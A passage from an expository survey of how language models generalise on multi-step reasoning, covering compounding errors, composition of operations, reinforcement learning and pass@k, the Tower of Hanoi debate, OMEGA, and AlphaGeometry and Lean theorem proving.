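If errors at different steps are not independent, accuracy per step determines very little about how often a whole solution is right. Suppose a model solves problems of 100 steps each and gets 99% of the steps right. If it gets every step wrong in 1% of the problems and makes no mistakes in the rest, 99% of its solutions are entirely right. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every problem, at a random step, none of its solutions is entirely right.

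Accuracy can fall faster as chains get longer than it would if errors were independent. The model that Liang and colleagues trained on single operations got 91.8% of three-operation chains right. If its errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, it would have got 0.918³, or 77%, of nine-operation chains right, but it got only 22.3%. Each step must have become less reliable in longer chains, perhaps because the model had more text to track or because duplication had lengthened the strings.

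The second assumption appears in the paper's own formula for repeated steps. Let ε be the probability of going wrong at a step, and c the probability that a solver which has gone wrong gets back to a correct value. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c / (c + ε) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues treat c as an upper limit, so their formula is an inequality. They argue that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong value will rarely lead to the right one by luck.

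A solver that checks its work doesn't depend on luck to recover from mistakes. If it has a 50% chance of noticing and repairing a mistake at each later step, c = 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the probability of being right settles at 0.5 / 0.51, about 98%, however long the calculation is. A chain of thought makes such repairs possible because the earlier steps remain in the text. But the model must still recognise its mistakes, and a model that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it again when it checks. The paper recommends methods that let a model refine its answers.

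Wei's automaton shows that error correction can keep a long calculation accurate. It rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up. It needed about 4,100 steps to multiply 4,096-bit numbers and got all 50 test products right. If each step had been right 99.9% of the time, independently and with no way to recover, fewer than 2% of the products would have been correct.

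### Two operations on four letters

Writing out steps didn't help the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained in DataAlchemy, an environment of letter strings. Its "shift" operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY, and its "rotate" operation moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The models wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

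The models got 100% of the solutions right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data, but 0.01% when it used a new combination of familiar operations. The table shows the results for the two parts of the solution separately.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
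| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models replicate patterns from their training data. When asked to shift twice, a model did the first shift correctly but then tended to rotate, following the most similar combination in its training data, shift–rotate. Given APPL, it would write NCCY and then CCYN instead of returning to APPL. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the trained order and still got the right answer, because shifting and rotating give the same result in either order.

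Two operations may be too few to teach composition, and the design of the test supports this objection. In the second row, every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The rule "after a shift, always rotate" therefore fitted the data as well as the rule "apply the operation named by the second label". The first row has the same problem with the operations exchanged. In the last two rows the labels never changed, so the models could fit the data without using them, just as Marcus's network could fit even numbers without learning about their last digit.

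Another test replaced shifting with a different operation, reversing the string. The models got 6.7% and 9.2% of the new combinations right, but each still learned only two operations, and the same ambiguity remained.

The models also quickly learned to handle the missing combination. Adding it at a rate of about 15 examples in every 100,000 was generally enough. So few examples could hardly teach a new operation on hundreds of thousands of possible strings. The models had more likely learned both operations already and needed evidence that the second label mattered. Zhao and colleagues rightly take the same result as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns.

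With more operations, the training data can rule out such shortcuts. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), small transformers learned to apply five functions in a row and write out each step. After training on 30 to 100 combinations, they handled 3,125 unseen ones almost perfectly. Neither a model trained only on single functions nor recurrent networks did so.

Liang and colleagues went further by keeping one of their five operations out of all the training chains, so it appeared in training only by itself. With written steps, accuracy on chains of nine operations was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation they excluded. If the test chains used the five operations equally often, about 87% of them would contain the excluded operation, so the model must have combined it with others in most cases. Qwen3-4B was pretrained, unlike the small transformers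 in DataAlchemy, but pretraining alone doesn't ensure success, since Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they fine-tuned larger pretrained models on their two operations.

### Teaching composition by reinforcement

All these models learned by imitating worked examples or correct answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model on its own attempts, and critics have argued that it only makes the model more likely to use methods it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up functions on strings. Their model first learned each function separately. It then learned through RL to combine functions in pairs it had not seen and in chains longer than any in its RL training. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Training on the same data by predicting the next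 token produced none of these results.

Two later studies had less success when RL started from separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of problems in finite fields, such as arithmetic modulo a prime number. RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, even though the models could solve every part on its own without them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained with RL alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. Models first trained on compositions reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

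The difference may come from how often the model succeeds at the start of training. RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem, it will solve only about 0.8% of problems and learn almost nothing from the rest. It is more likely to succeed early on pairs of known functions than on chains of four or five.

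*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on single operations with models trained on sequences of them. Each operation acted on stored data, for example by inserting 4 at a given position in the list 1, 2, 3. Training on single operations improved performance on those but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later combined their results. On these tasks, the scores of models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as problems grew, although the models carried out each operation nearly perfectly.

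Their explanation combines accumulating errors with unfamiliar situations. If ε is the error rate on single operations as they occur in training, the probability of failing on a sequence of T operations is at most

C · ε,

where C measures how much more often each situation arises over a whole sequence than in training on single operations. C is at least T even when the situations match perfectly, and it grows when a sequence leads to states that are rare in single exercises. For ten operations with a 1% error rate, a perfect match limits failures to 10%. Like the total-variation bound of Zhao and colleagues, this is only an upper limit, so a large C does not predict failure. In the other direction the reasoning is simpler. If a wrong first step always ruins a sequence, a model that completes 95% of sequences must get at least 95% of first steps right.

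He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions written by a program. It did well on problems of the trained size but much worse on larger ones, where a model trained with RL did better. This agrees with Yuan's result. However, Liang and colleagues had considerable success on longer chains with fine-tuning alone, so RL isn't essential for composition.

How well models generalise depends on the shape of a calculation as well as its length. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained with RL on this game generalised to more numbers and to arrangements of operations absent from training. The models learned balanced expressions like the one above first and remained weak on those that nest to the right, such as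 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 7 before it has written the part to be subtracted.

Accuracy drops similarly when ordinary mathematics problems are chained together. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. One pair defines X as the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. It then defines Y as X − 6 and uses Y in place of a number in the second problem. The share of problems that a small model solved on every attempt fell from 81.5% for the separate problems to 41.4% for the pairs. If the only difficulty were solving both problems, we would expect about 0.815², or 66%. The pairs' more awkward wording may explain some of the remaining gap.

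Training on such pairs also improved results on ordinary problems. With the same number of training problems, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 23.3% to 27.3% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 25.2% to 47.7% for one with 30 billion. Practice at composition may be only part of the cause. During ordinary RL, the smaller model came to solve about three quarters of its training problems on every attempt, so it could no longer learn from them. Joining problems made them hard enough to be useful again.

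These gains depend on the model already knowing the steps. When He and colleagues tested their sequence-trained models on tasks that needed a skill absent from training, such as working with points in several dimensions, the models improved only modestly. Models also do not always combine skills they have learned. *OMEGA* found that RL on separate mathematical skills seldom carried over to problems that required combining them.

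## Harder problems and unfamiliar strategies

A model that has learned a method can still fail on a harder problem in two ways. It may make mistakes because the method now takes many more steps, or it may keep using the method when only a different one would work. *OMEGA* tests for these failures separately by pairing each set of training problems with test problems that add one particular new difficulty.

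Its 40 problem generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, and the problems require about as much knowledge as the AIME competition. Each generator focuses on one solution method and has its own measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix. The three kinds of test follow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

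| Test | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Count them for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the GCD of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the GCD of two polynomials |
| Transformative | How many five-letter words can one spell with three c's, two a's and two t's? | How many n-letter words can one spell with n − 1 copies each of a, b and c? |

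In the last row, the training problem can be solved by counting case by case, according to how many c's the word contains. For words of n letters, the number of cases grows with n, and it is easier to count the strings that the supply of letters rules out. There are 3ⁿ strings of n letters, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Another transformative test concerns polynomials. The training problems have roots that a solver can find by trying fractions, but x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 has no such root. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels the middle terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic in t⁵. Solving it gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

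The OMEGA team first tested four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four scored close to 100% at the lowest levels of complexity, but their scores fell towards zero as complexity rose. On one type of problem, allowing up to 32 attempts brought success close to 100% at low levels but left it at zero at level 6. Yet a program could solve an example from that level by tracking just 36 states.

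### Less calculation and more guessing

The team checked whether arithmetic slips, which are more likely in longer problems, explained the decline. They used problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows left after discarding any row that can be made by adding multiples of the others. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. The standard way to find the rank is to subtract multiples of rows from one another until as many rows as possible contain only zeros, then count the remaining rows.

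For the problems DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, the team had o4-mini label each line of the written reasoning as a calculation, a guess about the answer, or something else. Calculation fell from about 65% of the text at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, while the share of guesses grew. The calculations were more often correct at the higher levels.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the sample contained only wrong answers. A model that works through the whole calculation for a small matrix will be wrong only if it makes a calculation error, so such errors are bound to be common among its failures, while a model that guesses the rank of a large matrix can be wrong without making one. The shrinking share of responses that used calculation is better evidence that calculation errors were not the main problem, because it points to DeepSeek-R1 having stopped carrying out the method.

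More reasoning did not always help either. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses at the lowest level, the model first reached the right answer and then changed it.

### Rewarding the old method

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using 1,000 problems for each experiment. In the exploratory experiments, the training problems came from levels 1 and 2 and the harder test problems from level 3. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Across all areas, they averaged 38 and 19 points, according to the developers' summary of *OMEGA*.

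The team suggests the model had seen too little geometry in pretraining for reward-based training to build on. Training on a wider range of levels did not reliably extend the gains. After training on GCD problems from levels 1 to 4, the model got 3% right at level 5, the same as before.

Gains on combined skills were also small. RL raised accuracy on one skill tested on its own, rotating polygons, by almost 70 points from 13%, but most combinations of skills improved by about 6 points or less. On the transformative tests, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants on which the old method still worked. For matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70% to about 40%.

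These runs are poor evidence that RL cannot teach a new strategy, because the old one solved every problem for which the team gave a reward. Training did not push the model towards alternatives, just as it did not push Marcus's network to learn about odd numbers. The matrix result does show that such training made the model worse at problems it had often been able to solve.

### Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles to test models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They chose puzzles because a simulator can check every move and the experimenter can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

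In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to about zero after 8 or 9 disks. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

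Some of this collapse would occur even if a model were equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.9973, independently of the others, solves the 8-disk puzzle half the time. Each further disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate, to 25% for 9 disks, 6% for 10 and 0.4% for 11. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study with nine puzzles, also notes how quickly errors compound as disks are added.

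Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It almost always solved the 5-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

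In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments instead. The clearest error was in the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original study included larger groups and counted every one as a failure.

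Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases in a revised version. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, so the unsolvable cases do not explain those failures. But among solvable puzzles, those with more pairs are not always harder. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It reliably handled 100 pairs in a boat with four seats, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so the 197 crossings repeat a single safe trip. With three seats, there are far fewer safe moves, and the solver has to search for them.

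Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But 8 disks take only about 2,600. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models ended their answers early, as one did when it wrote that it would avoid making the answer too long.

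Stopping early can't explain the errors Shojaee and colleagues recorded. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, when the models were still writing out the solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers with a 30,000-token limit and concluded that output length was not the main cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks.

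### When models can run code

Lawsen's remaining objection was that writing out thousands of moves tests patience more than understanding. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and they compare using one to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

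Both sides have a point, since a model can recall a famous program without being able to work it out itself. Apple's evidence that the models could not follow an algorithm is also limited. The researchers put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models did no better. But the algorithm for the checkers puzzle tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. Following it by hand can take much more work than writing out the solution, so it was unlikely to help.

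Koplow and colleagues avoid the problem of recall by using random Boolean functions. In September 2026 they reported results for two strong recent models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Depth is again the number of known terms in the function. Random guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts.

| Depth | Sol 5.6 without tools | Opus 4.8 without tools | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
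|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Each problem comes with 32 examples, and on average half of the known terms affect each one. A model that cancels all of these terms at depth 255 therefore has to evaluate about 4,000 terms, so even rare mistakes would make most of its answers wrong unless it corrected those mistakes.

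The team also tested whether writing a program helps by making the method clearer. They let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in view but no longer let the models run it. Accuracy on the next step was below 1%, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. The models could state the method but needed the computer to carry it out. Much simpler networks can also benefit from tools. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent models that learned to use a search tool solved problems on graphs with 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in training.

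### New maps and longer paths

A study of route-finding shows the difference between new problems and longer ones especially clearly. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write the shortest path between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. The networks first trained on random walks on every map, which showed which points were connected, but they saw examples of shortest paths on only one map. The networks found more than 90% of the shortest paths on the other maps when these were no longer than the examples. They failed increasingly often on longer paths, even on the map that the examples came from.

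The team split each long path into two halves of familiar length and tested the halves separately.

| Path length | Both halves solved | Whole path solved, if both halves were | Whole path solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| 31 to 40 | 79.6% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The halves became only slightly harder, so most of the decline came from joining them. The transformers had to write each path without planning it first, so the result may not apply to models that reason in writing.

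Success at 30 steps rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the training data consisted of paths slightly longer than 30 steps. Much larger numbers of shorter paths made little difference, and paths of 80 steps made performance worse.

RL did not extend the range in this way. It kept networks stable over many rounds of training, while networks trained on correct paths eventually overfitted. But the RL-trained networks never outperformed the best of those trained on correct paths. Tong and colleagues note that RL is most useful when good solutions are hard to produce but easy to check. Here a program could supply every correct path, so there was little left to discover through RL.

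### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can give a model new abilities or only bring out those it already has. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues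 concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions already within its range, but often narrows that range. Training on a stronger model's solutions could widen it.

A model might also reach a right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. The researchers checked for this by reading the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

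The figures in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) help explain how the curves can cross. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers that rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and that RL raises one rate to 50% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 1% to 25%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. The paper also warns that limits on output length can create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to write longer or less disciplined solutions and so reach the limit more often.

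Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offer a proof that RL is limited by the base model. They study a common form of RL that rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability Q, the best possible result of this training is a probability of

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ),

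where a is a number above 1 that grows as the penalty weakens. With a = 100, a Q of 1% becomes 50%, a Q of 0.01% becomes 1%, and a Q of zero stays at zero.

The proof is correct, but its limit is less strict than it sounds. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so Q is never exactly zero, and with a weak enough penalty even a tiny Q can grow large. The formula also describes the ideal result for questions in the training distribution. Generalisation depends on how practice on one question affects a different one, which the formula does not cover.

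The main practical obstacle, as with long chains of string functions, is that RL has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that an ordered series of problems can overcome this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can make a model more reliable at steps it sometimes gets right, until the model can complete chains that were previously out of reach. For example, a model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will complete all 20 about 36% of the time.

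The base model would not produce a solution in 256 attempts, so by the pass@k measure this is a new ability. Critics could still argue that the model already knew every step, but the experiments by Yuan and colleagues on combining string functions suggest that combining known steps is itself a skill RL can teach. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) also argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. *OMEGA* cites *ProRL* for the finding that RL helps most where the base model struggles, but the shorter runs in *OMEGA* did not consistently show this pattern.

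Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that RL changes. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

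A sampling method that makes the base model's most likely solutions even more likely, without training, brought no consistent gain on these problems. It should have matched RL if that were all RL did. Inserting the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from tokens that the base model would not have chosen. But the base model could continue from those tokens by itself, which suggests that RL had mainly taught the model which approach to take and that pretraining had supplied most of the skill needed to carry it out.

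### Saturated benchmarks and long calculations

The scores for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and AI systems have since solved open problems, including Navier–Stokes. Some benchmarks are also saturated, so they can no longer distinguish between the best models. The best scores on GSM8K, for example, had passed 95% by 2024.

All of this is consistent with the near-zero scores that Koplow and colleagues found at large depths. GSM8K has a fixed set of problems, so a model can solve them all. In a generated test, the experimenter can keep adding terms or disks, and any model that makes uncorrected mistakes at a steady rate will eventually fail, though better models fail at greater depths. In Koplow and colleagues' tests without tools, Sol 5.6 solved every problem at depth 15, while a Qwen model with 30 billion weights lost accuracy at lower depths.

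The choice of scale can also hide progress. If a model halves its error rate per step, it can complete solutions twice as long with the same chance of success. On the Tower of Hanoi, that adds only one disk, and even a hundredfold improvement adds fewer than seven. Larger versions of the puzzle need no new ideas, whereas a difficult mathematics problem may have a short solution that depends on one.

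## Geometry and formal proof: training on problems the system makes itself

*OMEGA* trained its model on fixed sets of problems. A system with an exact checker can also generate its own problems, attempt them, train on the solutions that pass the check, and move on to harder problems. The check has to be exact because a wrong solution that passed in one round would become a training example in the next.

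For such a system, what counts as "beyond the training data" changes with each round of training. A problem may be unlike anything the system had solved at the start but close to several problems it had solved after five rounds, so the system can reach it by a series of short steps. The transformers that taught themselves to add 100-digit numbers progressed this way, one digit at a time. A high final score reflects all the rounds together, so it doesn't show how far the system could generalise in any one round.

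### How AlphaGeometry makes its problems

AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, is the simplest case because it generated all its problems in a single round, before training began. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which combines a hand-written deduction program with a transformer with 151 million weights. Few human geometry proofs exist in computer-readable form, so the team produced its own in four steps.

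1. A generator draws a random figure, adding one object at a time, such as the midpoint of a side or the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle.
2. The deduction program applies rules of geometry, and algebra on angles, lengths and ratios, until it finds nothing new. The result is the figure's deduction closure, which contains every fact the program can derive.
3. For each fact, the program traces the deductions back to a minimal set of premises. Those premises and the fact make up a problem, and the deductions between them are its proof.
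4. The proof may use points that the problem could be stated without. The generator moves these from the problem into the proof, as extra constructions.

Suppose the random figure is a triangle ABC with AB = AC, together with D, the midpoint of BC. The program deduces that BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides are equal. The triangles are therefore congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal. This result involves only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D. The training problem is therefore to prove that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, and the proof begins by constructing the midpoint of BC.

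Trinh and colleagues use the same theorem to show how the trained system works. The deduction program first derives everything it can from the problem. If it doesn't reach the goal, the transformer proposes one new point, here the midpoint D, and the program runs again with that point added. On olympiad problems, the system keeps up to 512 alternative sets of constructions and adds points for up to 16 rounds.

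Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the rules available. An ancient proof credited to Pappus compares triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB, and adds nothing to the figure. The transformer therefore has to learn which points help this particular program. It suggested more useful points when it was trained first on all 100 million generated proofs, 91% of which needed no extra point, than when it was trained only on the 9 million that needed one.

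### Scores on olympiad problems

The test set was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000 that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. AlphaGeometry solved 25. On the same scale, with partial marks converted into fractions of a problem, the average gold medallist scored 25.9 and the average silver medallist 22.9. The deduction program alone solved 14. It solved 15 when GPT-4 suggested extra points to add to the diagram, and 18 with points chosen using hand-written rules. GPT-4 by itself solved none.

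The team found none of the 30 olympiad problems among its training examples. It did find nearly 20 of the 231 problems in an easier collection, which contains many well-known theorems, so the generator had rediscovered some standard geometry by chance. Most generated proofs were short. Only about 0.05% were longer than the average proof that AlphaGeometry found for the olympiad problems, but a few were longer than any of those proofs.

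AlphaGeometry's proof for a problem from the 2004 IMO was more general than the problem required. Tracing back through the proof, the system found that the premise that a certain point was a midpoint had never been used, so the proof still holds when that point moves.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems in a set covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. The new version also solved all 30 problems in the older set. It trained on about 300 million theorems generated from random figures larger than the first version's, and half of the theorems had proofs that used extra points. The team never started from human problems, which rules out one source of contamination. *Proposing and solving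 olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes a rival system, TongGeometry, that also solved all 30 problems. TongGeometry used statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems to guide its search, so it is harder to say how new the test problems were to it.

Much of AlphaGeometry 2's success came from search. When the system used only its transformers' most likely suggestion, it solved just two of 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions but no search tree, it solved nine. The transformers also needed little training by the standards of language models. The new deduction program solved 16 of the 50 problems alone, and adding a transformer trained on about 200 million tokens raised this to 27. These results suggest that the transformer helps more by narrowing the search than by finding the solution directly.

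### Solving the same problems without learning

An older method needs neither training nor extra points. The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün's method turns a geometry problem into equations between coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. To prove the theorem about base angles, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes

x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², or c(c − 2x) = 0.

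The base angles are equal if their tangents are, which means

y/x = y/(c − x), or y(c − 2x) = 0.

B and C are different points, so c is not zero. The premise then gives c − 2x = 0, and the conclusion follows. Wu's method does this kind of elimination systematically for problems with many more variables, and it also finds the side conditions, such as c ≠ 0.

Trinh's team had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 olympiad problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that it solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. Wu's method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds on a laptop, and two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Combined with AlphaGeometry's deduction program, it solved 21.

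The success of Wu's method makes solving the problems weak evidence of the insight that a human contestant would need. It doesn't mean that the problems have a shortcut, because the method is a general procedure. It is less informative about AlphaGeometry's transformer, whose only task is to choose extra points.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tested the transformer's role by replacing it. When they added points at random, their program solved 25 of the 30 problems. They then wrote rules that favour points where the figure shows a coincidence, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. This version, HAGeo, solved 28 without any neural network. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.

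| Method | Extra points come from | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's deduction program | None | 14 |
| The same program | Hand-written rules | 18 |
| The same program with Wu's method | None | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | A transformer | 25 |
| HAGeo's deduction program | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written rules | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several transformers | 30 |

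HAGeo's deduction program is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, and it can prove that two differently defined points are the same, which the older program could not. The second and fourth rows use the same deduction program, so comparing them is the fairest test of the transformer. There the transformer solved seven more problems than hand-written rules did, or six without the disputed proof, so it had learned something useful about where to put points. But on these 30 problems, a faster program could make up for lacking that knowledge by trying more points. Duan and colleagues consider most of the 30 fairly easy for olympiad problems, and have built a set of 409 with an average difficulty of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.85 for the older set.

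### Proving a theorem in Lean

Geometry has its own small language and its own deduction program. For most other mathematics, researchers use Lean, which has a large human-written library of definitions and proofs called Mathlib.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe proving in Lean as a single-player game. Lean shows the current state, which lists what the prover may assume and the goals that remain. The prover writes a command called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it with an error message or shows the new state. Suppose the statement to prove is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". Another splits that goal into Q and P, each of which follows from the assumption. When no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the complete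 proof.

The prover's choices are unlimited because a tactic can introduce an object that does not appear in the theorem. For example, to prove that some prime number is larger than n, it can introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Every prime up to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by that prime leaves a remainder of 1. Since p divides n! + 1 exactly, it must be larger than n. Once p is introduced, the rest of the proof is routine. Introducing p plays the same role as drawing the midpoint did in the isosceles triangle.

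Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but a valid proof can still be a copy of one in the training data.

### Test sets that make copying harder

Mathlib contains many theorems that differ only slightly, such as one about adding a number on the left and another about adding it on the right. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test theorem by adapting the proof it was trained on. *LeanDojo* (2023) collected 98,734 theorems with their proofs from Mathlib and offers a harder split, in which each test proof relies on at least one premise (an existing theorem or definition) that no training proof used.

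When a premise appears in none of the training proofs, a model has to infer from the premise's statement when it is useful. LeanDojo's own prover, ReProver, searches the premises available at that point in the library and adds the most promising ones to the transformer's input, so the transformer doesn't need to have memorised their names. The split therefore tests whether a prover can use an unfamiliar premise, but not whether it can combine familiar ones in a new way.

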